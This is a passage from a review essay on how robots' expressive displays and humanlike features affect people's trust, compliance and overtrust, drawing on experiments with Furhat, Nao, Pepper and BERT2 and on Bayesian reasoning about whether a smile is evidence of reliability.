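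Reviewing earlier work with adults, Zibetti and colleagues cite an experiment in which an expressive robot head persuaded people to be more helpful towards it, and another in which a humanoid without a sophisticated face won people's cooperation through full-body movements. They also cite Ghazali and colleagues (2018), who studied social cues and resistance to persuasion, for the view that adults respond more socially to a persuasive robot when it displays more such cues. But in an experiment by Becker and colleagues (2023), a humanlike robot that displayed emotion received less trust and cooperation than a neutral one in a cooperative game with coins. Zibetti and colleagues point out that the same smile can mean opposite things in a cooperative game and a competitive one. People deciding whether to hand over money may have reason to be suspicious of a robot that smiles at them.

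### The shape of the face

A robot's face can affect people even when it is still. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, tested this with Furhat, a robot head that projects a digital face onto a mask from behind. They gave it eight faces, one for each combination of large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows. They expected babyish features to inspire trust, partly because earlier research had found that courts convict baby-faced defendants less often.

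Thirty-two people at the University of Sheffield sat opposite the robot and saw all eight faces in turn. They rated each face on five statements, such as "I can trust the robot", and decided how much money to risk on it in a trust game. In this game, an investor gives some tokens to a partner, the tokens typically triple or quadruple in value, and the partner chooses how many to return.

Round eyes raised both the ratings and the investments. On the seven-point scale, the four faces with round eyes averaged 4.3 and the four with narrow eyes averaged 3.7. Large eyes made no difference overall, and participants described them as "very intense" or "alien in appearance". The most trusted face had small round eyes and thin eyebrows. Thin eyebrows did slightly better than thick ones, but chance could explain the difference.

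The investments make this study more convincing than one based on ratings alone, though they weren't fully independent of the ratings. Participants entered both in the same web app while looking at the same face, and someone who has just rated a face as trustworthy may feel they ought to invest in it. Seeing eight versions of one head in a row also draws more attention to the eyes than meeting a single robot would. The stakes were low too, since participants were playing for a chance at one of two £25 vouchers.

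It is harder to say whether anyone invested too much. If tokens triple in value, handing one over is profitable only if the partner returns more than a third of what it receives. Participants never learned what any of the faces returned, and the experiment set no return rate to compare with their trust. It does show that people's estimates varied with the roundness of the eyes, which was irrelevant to how the partner would play because the same machine ran behind all eight faces. If a round-eyed face and a narrow-eyed one return the same share, a person who expects more from the round-eyed one must be wrong about at least one of them.

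Both money games, Furhat's and Nexi's, ask whether a partner will treat the player fairly, which is a question about warmth more than competence.

### Humanlike bodies and dull work

Experiments on obedience compare whole robot bodies. Most borrow from Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter pressed people to continue with something they wanted to stop. For ethical reasons, the modern versions use boring tasks. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), about half of the participants followed a robot's instructions to carry on with a tedious task, such as renaming computer files by hand, after they had said they wanted to stop. The researchers compared robots with different bodies and found no effect on obedience. They also found no detectable difference between people who thought the robot was autonomous and those who thought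 it was remote-controlled.

In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) had participants practise searching blurry radar images for hostile vehicles while a coach gave them feedback. Participants could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready, but there was no test. The coach responded to the first four requests by urging them to keep practising, from "Please continue with practice" to telling them that continuing was "absolutely essential". The fifth request ended the session. The researchers measured compliance as the time between the first request and the fifth.

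The first experiment had 60 civilians and three coaches: a woman from the research team, a Nao, and a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a camera and a 3D-printed shell. Half the participants had the coach beside them, and the other half saw the coach on live video. In the second experiment, 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy had a coach in the room. The researchers added Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall, because they suspected that the Nao and the Roomba had been too small and cute for people to obey them much. The table gives the average extra practice in minutes. The human-likeness scores come from a database that rates robots' appearance from 0 to 100.

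| Coach | Human likeness | Extra practice, civilians | Extra practice, cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Nao | 46 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Baxter | 27 | not used | 7.8 |
| Modified Roomba | 0.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 |

People stayed more than twice as long for the person as for any robot, and the differences between the robots were small enough to be due to chance. They did not stay longer for Baxter despite its size. The cadets, who live under a chain of command, stayed no longer for the robots than the civilians did. People also kept working properly whichever coach they had, and found about the same share of the vehicles.

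With only 20 or so people per coach, an experiment like this can miss a real difference, but the published averages make a large one unlikely. In the two experiments combined, people stayed about 1.5 minutes less for the Nao than for the Roomba, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.5 minutes less to 1.25 minutes more. People stayed 12 to 19 minutes longer for the human coach than for the Nao, so if looking human helped the Nao at all, it probably added very little by comparison.

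The human coach differed from the Nao in much more than looks, so that gap doesn't measure the effect of human likeness either. She had a natural voice, and a participant could annoy or disappoint her by giving up. Haring and colleagues acknowledge that a very lifelike android might have an effect closer to the human coach's than to the Nao's, but they didn't test one.

Haring and colleagues suggest that people treated the Nao and the Roomba alike because both robots used the same synthetic voice and script. The experiments on gesture and gaze support this, because compliance changed when the robot's behaviour changed but its body stayed the same. If they are right, a humanoid shape would matter mostly because it lets a robot make gestures that a vacuum cleaner can't, such as nodding or crossing its arms.

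Physical presence had a modest effect. Across all three coaches, civilians practised for an extra 15.6 minutes when the coach was in the room and an extra 11.7 minutes when it was on video. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but narrowly reached it once the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before the first request. Haring and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to carry out an unusual request when the robot was in the room than when it was on video.

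A good deal of the compliance in these studies does not depend on a face, voice or humanlike body. Faber and colleagues told 44 students that an experiment was over and left each of them alone to wait for their course credit. A service table on wheels then drove in, carrying a tablet with an invitation to answer 300 more questions. Thirty-two of the 44 picked up the tablet, though they were free to sit and wait. Students said they wanted to help or were curious. Students who met a table 95 centimetres high answered 133 questions on average, against 81 for a version 132 centimetres high. This is the reverse of the pattern among humans, where tall people tend to be more persuasive than short ones. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance and needs repeating.

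### Authority

Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that a robot's apparent authority may matter more than its body. The Georgia Tech researchers had the same idea about the fire, and the evidence outside emergencies is no clearer. McClurg cites one study in which people complied more with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, and another in which a person working with both a human and a robot was influenced more by whichever had authority. But Faber and colleagues report that Saunderson and Nejat (2021) found people more willing to follow a robot presented as a peer than one presented as an authority figure.

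Results may differ partly because the robots made different kinds of request. People accept that a robot running an experiment can decide when the work is finished, as a supervisor would. But a robot that offers advice has to persuade people, and they may resent it if it acts as if it has authority over them. If so, a commanding manner would help an evacuation robot more than a household robot that recommends a recipe. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varies both the robot's authority and the kind of request.

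The evidence is mixed on whether human likeness makes people comply more with robots that enforce rules. McClurg cites a study in which people complied more often with a robot security guard when they saw it as more humanlike, but also one in which people were reluctant to accept punishment from a robot. Four other studies in the review varied human likeness and found no significant effect on compliance. However, Haring and colleagues cite work by Natarajan and Gombolay (2020) in which a robot's behaviour and human likeness were the strongest predictors of trust and compliance. More of these studies found no significant effect than found one, but small studies often miss small effects, so counting results is a poor way to settle the question.

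### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis deals with this problem by statistically combining the results of many studies. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch published one on humanlike robots in 2021. They searched more than 4,800 papers and found 78 usable studies with about 6,000 participants. From these they took 187 effect sizes, each a measure of how much a humanlike feature changed some outcome. Humanlike features included a robot's physical form, how it communicated and moved, and how people described it, so giving a robot a name and a life story would count.

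On average, humanlike features had a positive effect on how people perceived robots, on their attitudes and feelings towards them, and on how they behaved, according to TU Berlin's *Friend or Tool* (2021), a summary from the university where Roesler and Manzey worked. The picture is less positive for particular outcomes:

- **Perception.** People saw humanlike robots as more intelligent or likeable, for example, but there was no evidence that they saw them as safer.
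- **Attitudes.** The average effect was positive. Even so, the researchers say that evidence is lacking for the common belief that robots need a humanlike design to win trust and acceptance.
- **Behaviour.** The average effect was positive here too, but people did not perform better on tasks they shared with a humanlike robot.

Results also varied by setting. They were consistently positive for social robots, such as those in care and education, but mixed for robots that people use as tools. In some of Roesler's own experiments, a humanlike appearance or description lowered trust in an industrial robot, perhaps because it obscured the robot's purpose. Superficial features had less effect than functional ones, such as eye movements that show what the robot is working on.

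Behaviour in the meta-analysis includes performance on joint tasks and reactions to the robot, so the positive average for behaviour is not an estimate of compliance. A person can respond warmly to a robot without doing what it says. The 187 effect sizes come from only 78 studies, so many of them describe the same participants. The meta-analysis supports the claim that humanlike features usually make people think better of a social robot, but it gives less support to the claim that they make people obey it.

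In these experiments, people's ratings of a robot did not always match how they acted toward it. Nexi's four movements lowered trust but did not affect how much people liked it, so a questionnaire about liking would have missed the result. The shorter service table got more answers than the taller one. Students reported less discomfort with it but rated it no warmer or more competent. In the Furhat study, ratings and investments changed in the same direction.

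The evidence that a robot's expressive behaviour affects what people do is stronger than the evidence for its body form. Expressive behaviour changed people's rankings, donations, bead choices and how quickly they left a room. The evidence on body form comes mostly from the obedience studies, which found little or no effect on people's actions. Eye shape is an exception, as it affected how much money people risked in one small study.

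### Why this is not yet overtrust

More compliance is evidence of overtrust only if complying was a mistake. In most of these experiments it was harmless. In the bead task no choice was wrong, and the students who answered 133 questions for a table lost a little time and had said they were happy to help. In some experiments complying was good for people. Haring and colleagues mention robots that persuaded people to adopt healthier habits, lose weight or use less energy at home.

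The radar coach came closest to giving bad advice. The researchers set every score participants saw slightly above the pass mark, yet the coach still told them to practise. Several participants later said its feedback wasn't very useful. But the task was difficult and the margin narrow, so another ten minutes of practice was a reasonable precaution. The test they were practising for did not exist, so nobody could find out whether the practice would have helped.

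Because the stakes were low, it is also risky to apply these results to a robot with a dangerous job. Suppose a robot gives 80 pieces of good advice and 20 pieces of bad advice, and people can't tell them apart. They accept 60 per cent of both kinds when the robot gives no expressive cues, and 75 per cent of both when it nods confidently, so the nod leads them to accept 12 more pieces of good advice and 3 more pieces of bad advice. If good advice gains them one point and bad advice loses them one, as it might in a laboratory game, they end up 9 points better off. If good advice gains them 3 points and bad advice loses them 17, as in the earlier examples, the same rise in compliance gains them 36 points and loses them 51, leaving them 15 points worse off.

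To test whether expressive cues cause overtrust, an experiment would therefore need a robot with a known success rate that is sometimes wrong, and participants who lose something real when they follow its bad advice. It would compare an expressive version of the robot with a plain one and record acceptance of good and bad advice separately. A cue that raised acceptance of good advice from 60 to 75 per cent and left acceptance of bad advice at 60 would help people tell good advice from bad, whereas the nod in the example only makes them agree more often. McClurg cites a study in which a robot's credibility did not affect whether people complied with it. If that result holds up, people may do what a robot asks without first judging whether it is likely to be right.

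## Why would a friendly display change what people believe about reliability?

A friendly display could lead someone to rely on a robot by raising their estimate of its chance of success, or by making them reluctant to turn it down whatever they think of its chances. Most of the proposed explanations concern the estimate and assume that people treat a smile as evidence of how well the robot works. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the weight that such evidence should have.

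### How much evidence is a smile?

Suppose that half of all robots succeed at a job 95 per cent of the time and the other half 60 per cent. A person who knows nothing else about a robot should expect it to succeed 77.5 per cent of the time. The robot then smiles warmly as it reaches for a tray. The odds that it is one of the good robots start at 1 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the person multiplies those odds by how many times more common the smile is on good robots than on poor ones. If it is four times as common, the odds become 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8, and the expected success rate is

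0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88.

If every robot smiles this way, the multiplier is 1 and the expected rate stays at 0.775.

With the payoffs used earlier, relying on the robot is worthwhile only if its reliability is above 0.85. Someone who believes in the multiplier of 4 hands over the tray, but someone who knows that all the robots smile does not. If all the robots do smile, the person who hands over the tray expects to gain 0.6 per use but loses 1.5 on average, having applied Bayes' rule correctly to a false premise about smiles. A less extreme premise can have the same effect, since any multiplier above 2.5 takes the estimate past 0.85.

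A good robot completes 95% of its jobs and a poor one 60%, so each success multiplies the odds that a robot is good by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. Three successes in a row multiply them by just under 4. Someone who multiplies the odds by 4 after seeing a robot smile is therefore treating the smile as about as much evidence as three completed jobs.

People probably learn these multipliers from dealing with other people. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues (2020) argue that social cues in humans indicate real thoughts, intentions or abilities, whereas a robot can produce the same cues without them. They give gaze as an example. A listener who looks where you look usually understands what you mean, but a simple algorithm can make a robot do the same without understanding you.

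### From conversation to housework

Kwon, Jung and Knepper argued in 2016 that people generalise from a robot's social skill to its physical skill. *Perceived Robot Capability* (Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2015) had already measured this. Each of its 186 participants watched two of eight online videos in which a robot fetched a microwave meal while an actor washed dishes beside it. In some videos the robot was silent. In others it warned the actor that it was about to move backwards, chatted about basketball, or did both. It dropped the meal in half of the videos. Participants then rated how capable the robot was of 14 jobs, including laundry and child care.

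Robots that talked averaged 4.74 out of 7 on these jobs, and silent ones averaged 4.35. Robots that delivered the meal scored 1.27 points more than robots that dropped it, so talking raised scores about 30 per cent as much as doing the job did. Among robots that succeeded, the one that chatted scored higher than the one that gave warnings (5.59 against 5.18), although only the warnings related to the task. Some participants said the warnings revealed the robot's limits.

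A real physical improvement did no better. In a much smaller study by the same researchers, the robot fetched the meal in half the time, and its average rating rose from 3.66 to 4.00, a difference that could have been due to chance. Viewers noticed the extra speed but did not infer much from it about how the robot would do other jobs.

Malle and colleagues suggest that talking has this effect because people who see a robot use an advanced skill assume that it also has the simpler skills a human would need for that skill, and others that usually accompany it in humans. This assumption works well with people. A person who can tutor a child will also notice if the child is choking, but a tutoring robot may not.

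Inferring a robot's physical skill from its speech isn't always wrong. Expensive robots may have better speech and better arms, in which case talking would be some evidence of physical skill. In the experiment it was no evidence, because the robot was the same in every video. The ratings also measure what people think a robot can do, not how often they expect it to succeed. Someone may believe that a robot can do the laundry and still expect it to fail at one load in three.

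### From looks to functions

People also infer what a robot can do from its shape. Haring, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) named this the form-function attribution bias in *FFAB*. Axelsson (2022), in *Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches*, describes it as a mental shortcut from what people see to the functions they assume. Participants in Axelsson's research said they would expect a humanoid such as Pepper, but not a robotic dog, to converse.

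Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2024), in *Singing the Body Electric*, show how consistent these inferences are. They trained a statistical model on 165 robots, each rated from pictures by about 30 people, to predict the ratings from the robots' appearance. Compared with guessing the average rating, the model cut the squared error by 76 per cent for whether a robot could move around and handle things, but by only 31 per cent for competence. A robot's looks therefore give people a fairly definite idea of its physical functions and a vaguer one of its competence.

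The researchers did not compare the ratings with what the robots could really do. Many of the inferences about function must be right, since a robot without arms can't carry a tray. But arms only make the job possible. A person can tell very little from them about whether the robot will drop the tray one time in twenty or one time in three, and they need to know that to decide whether to rely on it.

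Different parts of the body also suggest different abilities. Malle and colleagues report that people expect perception, learning and action from a robot with a torso, arms and fingers, and feelings and moral judgement from one with facial and surface features such as eyelashes and skin. If so, a friendly face should mainly affect how well-meaning a robot seems, while hands should have more effect on how competent it seems. Eyes may be an exception. PsyPost's *the presence of eyes affects perception of mind in robots* describes an experiment in which participants automatically associated robots with eyes with both agency (words such as "planful") and emotion. A robot that seems able to plan may also seem better at its job.

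Most of this evidence comes from pictures and videos, which is a serious limitation. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) found that a robot's behaviour and the way researchers described the robot changed how much of a mind people saw in it in virtual settings, but not in real ones.

### Expectations set before use

A person may form an estimate of how reliable a robot is from an advertisement or a salesperson, before the robot moves. Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, used descriptions to give 24 people either high or low expectations of a toy robot (Pleo, a dinosaur, or AIBO, a dog). The descriptions changed what people initially believed the robot could do, but after using it, those given low expectations were less disappointed and rated it as more competent than those given high expectations.

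The robots were equally capable whatever people had heard about them, but people given the modest description ended up rating them as more competent. The researchers had expected the opposite. This suggests that overselling a robot backfires once people use it, though there were only about six people for each combination of robot and description. It also means that a modest description does not reliably keep trust low.

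What people see a robot do seems to outweigh what they have heard about it. In *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot*, Horstmann and Krämer (2020) had 162 people read about Nao, a small humanoid, as either a helpful assistant or a threatening competitor, and then interact with it. Whether Nao showed high or low interaction skill had the strongest influence on their evaluations, affecting how competent it seemed as well as how sociable. This is only partly reassuring, because the behavior that outweighed the description was itself a social skill.

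### Three weeks without a problem

Trust also grows without any display when nothing goes wrong. The cat-feeding experiment by Ullrich and colleagues measured how fast this happens. Before the imaginary safari began, each participant watched a video of the robot preparing food either well or badly, and read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. The robot then fed the cat without fail for three weeks.

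| | Trust (0–10) | Checks per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the safari | 5.0 | – |
| Week 1, no failures | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2, no failures | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3, no failures | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Week 4, three failures in a row | 3.4 | 2.6 |

By the end, 64 of 110 participants had lost the cat. The cat could survive two and a half days without food, so checking every second day, or about 3.5 times a week, would have kept it safe. Participants started close to that rate but gradually moved away from it.

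Some of the growth in trust was justified. Under Laplace's rule, introduced in the discussion of the simulated fires, the estimated chance of success is 8/9 (0.89) after seven successful days and 22/23 (0.96) after 21. The drop in checks is harder to defend. A jammed feeder stays jammed, so failures tend to come together. If they were independent, a robot that fails one day in 23 would fail two days in a row only about once in 530 pairs of days. Three good weeks also give little evidence of how long a breakdown would last.

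Ullrich and colleagues expect the problem to get worse outside the laboratory, because people who get good results from a machine begin to use it in harder conditions. A driver who has used an autopilot safely on straight roads may switch it on along a winding mountain road, where its record no longer applies. A robot can also build a good record by choosing easy options. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), participants tended to confuse a capable, cautious robot with an incapable, cautious one, because the incapable robot chose safer options and so succeeded more often.

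In the cat experiment, people who had seen the successful video rated their trust in the robot at 6.5 before the safari, and those who had seen the bad one rated it at 3.5. A week later the scores were 7.6 and 6.8. The gap had nearly closed, mostly because the second group became more trusting. Neither the video nor the reviews had a detectable effect on how often people checked or how many cats died. The experiment did not vary how expressive the robot was, so it cannot show whether a friendly feeder would have led to more deaths.

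If a smile works like that video, it would mainly lead people to start using a robot, and their trust would then depend on the robot's record. Ullrich and colleagues also suggest that people may treat a run of good results as a personal relationship and feel that the robot won't let them down. A friendly manner could plausibly strengthen this feeling, but the researchers did not test this.

### When people comply out of politeness

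Someone can follow a robot without believing it is reliable. Malle and colleagues point out that people often know they are dealing with a machine but still answer its greeting, either to be polite or to play along. In one experiment, some participants lied to spare a robot's feelings.

The threshold rule can also account for politeness. Suppose that refusing the robot feels as bad as losing an amount c, so that not using it is worth −c instead of zero. Relying on the 77.5 per cent robot loses 1.5 on average, so a person with an accurate belief about its reliability will still rely on it if c is more than 1.5. That may be reasonable when the tray holds the person's own lunch, but it is harder to excuse when the tray holds a patient's medicine, because the patient bears the loss while the person only avoids an awkward moment.

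Some evidence suggests that people follow a robot more because they believe it than out of politeness, at least in factual tasks. *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021) reports that a robot influenced people who were unsure, but found no clear evidence that social pressure was the reason. However, the task involved no physical interaction with the robot, and the paper notes that results may differ when it does, particularly if emotions are involved. People may find it harder to refuse a robot that is physically in front of them.

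A friendly display can also make people more willing to use a robot because they like it, without changing how reliable they believe it is. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), people were more willing to use a friendly robot that talked about its limitations than a control robot, because they liked it more. A robot presented as capable had no such advantage. Having robots admit their weaknesses may therefore be a poor way to prevent overtrust, since a charming admission may lead people to use the robot more.

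Publishing the robot's success rate may correct a false belief, but it won't help someone who complies out of politeness. That person needs an easy way to decline, such as a button, or a robot that says at the start that they can ignore it, as in Holbrook and colleagues' virtual reality evacuation. Experimenters could distinguish false belief from politeness by asking participants in private how often they expect the robot to succeed, and rewarding accurate answers. If an expressive display increases compliance without changing these estimates, it has not changed what people believe about the robot's reliability.

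### When a display does carry information

A smile is good evidence only if it is more common on good robots than on poor ones, and remains so once manufacturers know that smiles sell robots. Suppose that 80 per cent of good robots smile and 20 per cent of poor ones do. A smile then multiplies the odds that a robot is good by 4. This multiplier falls as the makers of poor robots copy the smile. Once more than 32 per cent of poor robots smile, the multiplier is below the 2.5 needed to justify relying on the robot.

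The maker of a poor robot has less reason to copy a friendly display if the display costs more on a poor robot than on a good one. Suppose any company whose robot smiles must pay 10 for each failed job. That costs an average of 0.5 per job for a robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and 4 per job for one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If smiling brings in an extra 2 per job, only the maker of the good robot profits from it. Without the penalty, a smile costs both makers the same and both will use it.

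A display can also be informative if it changes from job to job according to the robot's estimate of its own error. Suppose a single robot succeeds at 95 per cent of easy jobs and 60 per cent of hard ones, and does equal numbers of each. If it nods before 80 per cent of the easy jobs and 20 per cent of the hard ones, it will succeed 88 per cent of the time after a nod and 67 per cent of the time otherwise. A person who relies on it only after a nod gains an average of 0.3 per job, counting the jobs they do themselves as zero, while a person who relies on it every time loses 1.5. These results depend on the robot's estimate being roughly right, so Pagliarani and colleagues say that confidence estimates should be checked against observed accuracy.

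### Do people learn to ignore it?

One objection is that people will soon stop believing smiles that mean nothing, and in the example they should. A good robot fails 5 per cent of the time and a poor one 40 per cent, so a single failure divides the odds that the robot is good by eight. If the smile led someone to start with odds of 4 to 1, one failure lowers them to 1 to 2, and the person then expects the robot to succeed about 72 per cent of the time. A poor robot has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in its first three jobs, so most people who have one would find out within days.

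Some people may be suspicious of a friendly robot. When someone is unreasonably generous for no clear reason, people imagine hidden "phantom costs". *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) reports that people also suspect a catch when a robot's offer is too generous. But a smile may be too ordinary to arouse the same suspicion.

People learn much less well from experience when failures are rare and serious. If a care robot drops a patient once in 50 lifts, when a good one would do so once in 200, it still has a 55 per cent chance of completing its first 30 lifts without an accident. If it does, the carers using it will have seen nothing to contradict its reassuring manner, and they will probably have become more confident in it, as the cat owners did.

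Experience with one robot also teaches people more about that robot than about smiles. If it smiles before every job, its owner sees it both succeed and fail after smiling and can learn how reliable it is. To learn that smiling robots are no more reliable than others, the owner would need to compare many robots, including some that don't smile. Most households will own one or two, so the next robot's smile may be as persuasive as the first one's.

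## What happens when an expressive robot makes mistakes?

In experiments, people judge the mistakes of expressive and blank-faced robots differently, though under Bayes' rule a dropped tray should count equally against both if expression is unrelated to how well the robot works. It isn't clear whether expressiveness helps or hurts a robot that fails. In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) found that most people preferred an apologetic robot that dropped an egg to a silent one that dropped nothing. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) concluded that expressiveness can make a robot's errors damage trust disproportionately.

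Both findings can be true, because the experiments used different kinds of error and made different comparisons.

### An apology for a dropped egg

Hamacher and colleagues had one robot play three candidates for a kitchen assistant job and asked people to choose between them. The robot, BERT2, has a humanoid upper body and a digital face. Participants stood beside it and took polystyrene eggs from its hand for a pretend omelette. Candidate A worked in silence and dropped nothing. Candidate B was also silent, but it dropped an egg and then tried again with its palm up. Candidate C could talk, and it asked whether the person was ready before each handover. It also dropped an egg, then said sorry with an exaggerated sad face and announced that it would try something different.

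BERT2 ran its own program, with no hidden operator. Twenty-one people completed the task with all three candidates, in varying order, and then rated them.

| Candidate | Dropped an egg | Trust (1–5) | Satisfaction (1–5) | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, silent | No | 2.57 | 2.23 | 6 |
| B, silent | Yes | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| C, talking and expressive | Yes | 2.66 | 2.76 | 15 |

Candidate C won despite taking about two minutes (50 per cent) longer than the others. Its speech recognition also failed in at least nine of the 21 sessions. One man chose it even though he had to say "yes" four times before it let go of the egg.

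The preference for C over B is clear, but the preference for C over A is less certain. If people had no preference between A and C, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would happen about 8 per cent of the time. Two of the people who chose C said they would reconsider if the job were at a workplace.

Choosing C was not necessarily overtrust, because dropping a polystyrene egg did no harm and the talking robot was easier to work with. One participant said that its voice "stopped me wondering what was happening next". The trust ratings are harder to justify, since C scored as well as A despite dropping an egg. Some participants may have given it credit for noticing its own mistake, a useful ability in a kitchen robot. But the researchers had programmed both the drop and the apology, so the apology was no evidence that BERT2 could detect a fallen egg.

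The experiment also can't show which part of C's behaviour won people over, because C combined the voice, the sad face, the apology and the warning. It had no talking candidate that dropped nothing, so we don't know how much trust C lost by dropping the egg.

### Lying to a robot

At the end of its session, candidate C asked participants whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. They could answer only yes or no, and at least nine seemed unsure what to say. One woman said "maybe", which the robot did not recognise, then said yes, but she chose candidate A on the questionnaire afterwards. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on a notepad. A man who refused C the job felt worse because its face looked so sad, although the researchers had not programmed it to react.

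Hamacher and colleagues conclude that people may lie to a robot to avoid hurting its feelings, but the woman is the only clear case they describe. The University of Bristol's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) mentions that "a third went as far as to lie to the robot". In context, "a third" means a third person, after two others who had reacted strangely, not a third of the participants.

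The woman's case is still useful because she told the robot one thing and said another in private. If the researchers had recorded only what she told the robot, they would have counted her among its supporters. Hamacher and colleagues also warn that people may be less willing to tell the truth to a robot that seems easily hurt, which could be dangerous if the robot is checking whether an elderly person has taken their medicine.

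### A faulty robot with odd requests

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger gap between ratings and actions. Participants met a home companion robot that either worked correctly or showed faults. The robot asked them to do several unusual things, such as pouring orange juice on a plant, which 27 of the 40 participants did. The faults lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but made little difference to whether they complied. Compliance did depend on the kind of request, for example whether its effects could be undone.

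Salem and colleagues compared a faulty robot with a working one and did not vary how expressive it was. Even alongside BERT2's apology, their result isn't evidence that expressive cues soften the effect of errors. It is closer to the result of the staged fire, where people followed a robot that had just gone round in circles.

People may have had a good reason to follow the robot's requests without believing that it was reliable. A robot that navigates badly may still be passing on what its owner wants. Participants may also have assumed that the researchers didn't mind what happened to the plant.

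### Pepper breaks the rules of conversation

Topoglu and colleagues tested an expressive robot and a plain one, each with and without errors, so they could examine how much an expressive robot loses when it fails, which Hamacher and colleagues could not. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Half of them met an animated Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while it listened. The other half met a motionless Pepper with the same lines.

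Each man interacted with the robot three times, starting each time with a four-minute chat about a subject such as travel or superpowers. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one he hadn't picked. Next he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and had a chance to change the ranking. Because he always gave his own answer before hearing Pepper's view, the researchers could see whether the robot had changed his mind.

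In the first two interactions, Pepper stayed on topic and gave sensible reasons. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the man to repeat himself and defended its choices with bad logic.

The researchers took four kinds of measurement:

- **Behaviour.** They counted from video how often each man changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion.
- **Opinion.** He answered questions about trust and rapport after each interaction.
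- **Brain activity.** A sensor on his forehead used near-infrared light to track oxygen levels in the front of the brain.
- **Hormones.** He gave saliva samples at three points, which the researchers tested for oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding.

The errors reduced the influence score by 60 per cent, from 0.25 to 0.10, according to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. Trust also dropped sharply for both the animated robot and the motionless one.

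Oxytocin rose during the errors, which surprised the researchers because they associated it with affection. Among men who met the animated Pepper, those with more oxytocin during the errors trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. In this group, two regions at the front of the brain also became more closely coordinated, one involved in noticing broken norms and the other in working out what others intend. Closer coordination predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence by the robot. This chain of associations did not appear with the motionless robot.

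Topoglu and colleagues interpret this as vigilance. In their view, people treat a motionless robot's error as a glitch, but treat the same error from an animated robot more like bad behaviour by a person.

### How much did expressiveness cost Pepper?

Accounts of the experiment differ on how a robot's expressiveness affected people's reactions to its mistakes. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Drexel University reports that trust fell sharply with both robots, but that the loss of trust affected people's behavior only with the expressive one. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), members of the research team, write in the popular article *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that errors damaged people's trust in the robot and its influence on them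 whether or not it was expressive, and that expressiveness changed "how their brains handled the moment".

The study gives more support to a closer link between trust and behaviour with the animated robot than to a bigger fall in trust. The men who lost the most trust in the animated robot were also the ones who stopped taking its advice, which could happen even if the average fall in trust was the same for both robots. Topoglu and colleagues write that expressiveness amplified the effects of error, but the effects they name are brain activity and the connection between brain and hormone measures.

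Even the closer link is uncertain, because each group had only about 25 men. As a rough guide, a simple correlation among 25 people has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If it were 0.45 with the animated robot and 0.35 with the motionless one, it would be significant in only one group, although the groups barely differed. A direct comparison would show a significant difference between the groups only if the correlations were about as far apart as 0.55 and zero. The researchers call their analysis of the chain exploratory, so the chain needs a new experiment designed to test it.

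The brain measurements can also be interpreted in more than one way. In *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, a doctoral dissertation that includes related experiments, Topoglu (2026) reports that activity in the same general area increased when people worked on mental tasks with a robot that made no mistakes. If the front of the brain becomes more active both when a robot helps with a puzzle and when it interrupts a conversation, that activity alone can't show that someone feels socially offended.

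The order of events is another problem, because in the main experiment the errors always came last, after the men had done two rounds of the same kinds of task. Some of them may have grown tired of the robot's suggestions, which would lower its influence even without errors. Topoglu and colleagues checked their account of oxytocin with the order counterbalanced, and describe the support as small but in the same direction. Order can matter. In a four-day experiment in the dissertation, people who began with a faulty robot reported more rapport when they switched to a faultless one.

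All the participants were young men, and Pepper was the only robot. Ayaz, the senior researcher, owns a small share of a company that makes the brain sensors, as Drexel University discloses. These limitations cast little doubt on the main result that errors reduced trust and influence, but they mean the special penalty for expressive robots is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

It was also sensible for people to be less influenced by Pepper once it began to give illogical reasons. If an animated manner does make people more alert to errors, it could help to correct overtrust once a robot starts to fail. The loss of influence would be harmful only if people kept avoiding a robot that was reliable enough to use. De Visser, another of the researchers, told George Mason University that trust should be calibrated rather than maximised. The experiment can't show whether the men's trust ended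 up well calibrated, because there was no correct ranking of the paintings.

### How both findings can be true

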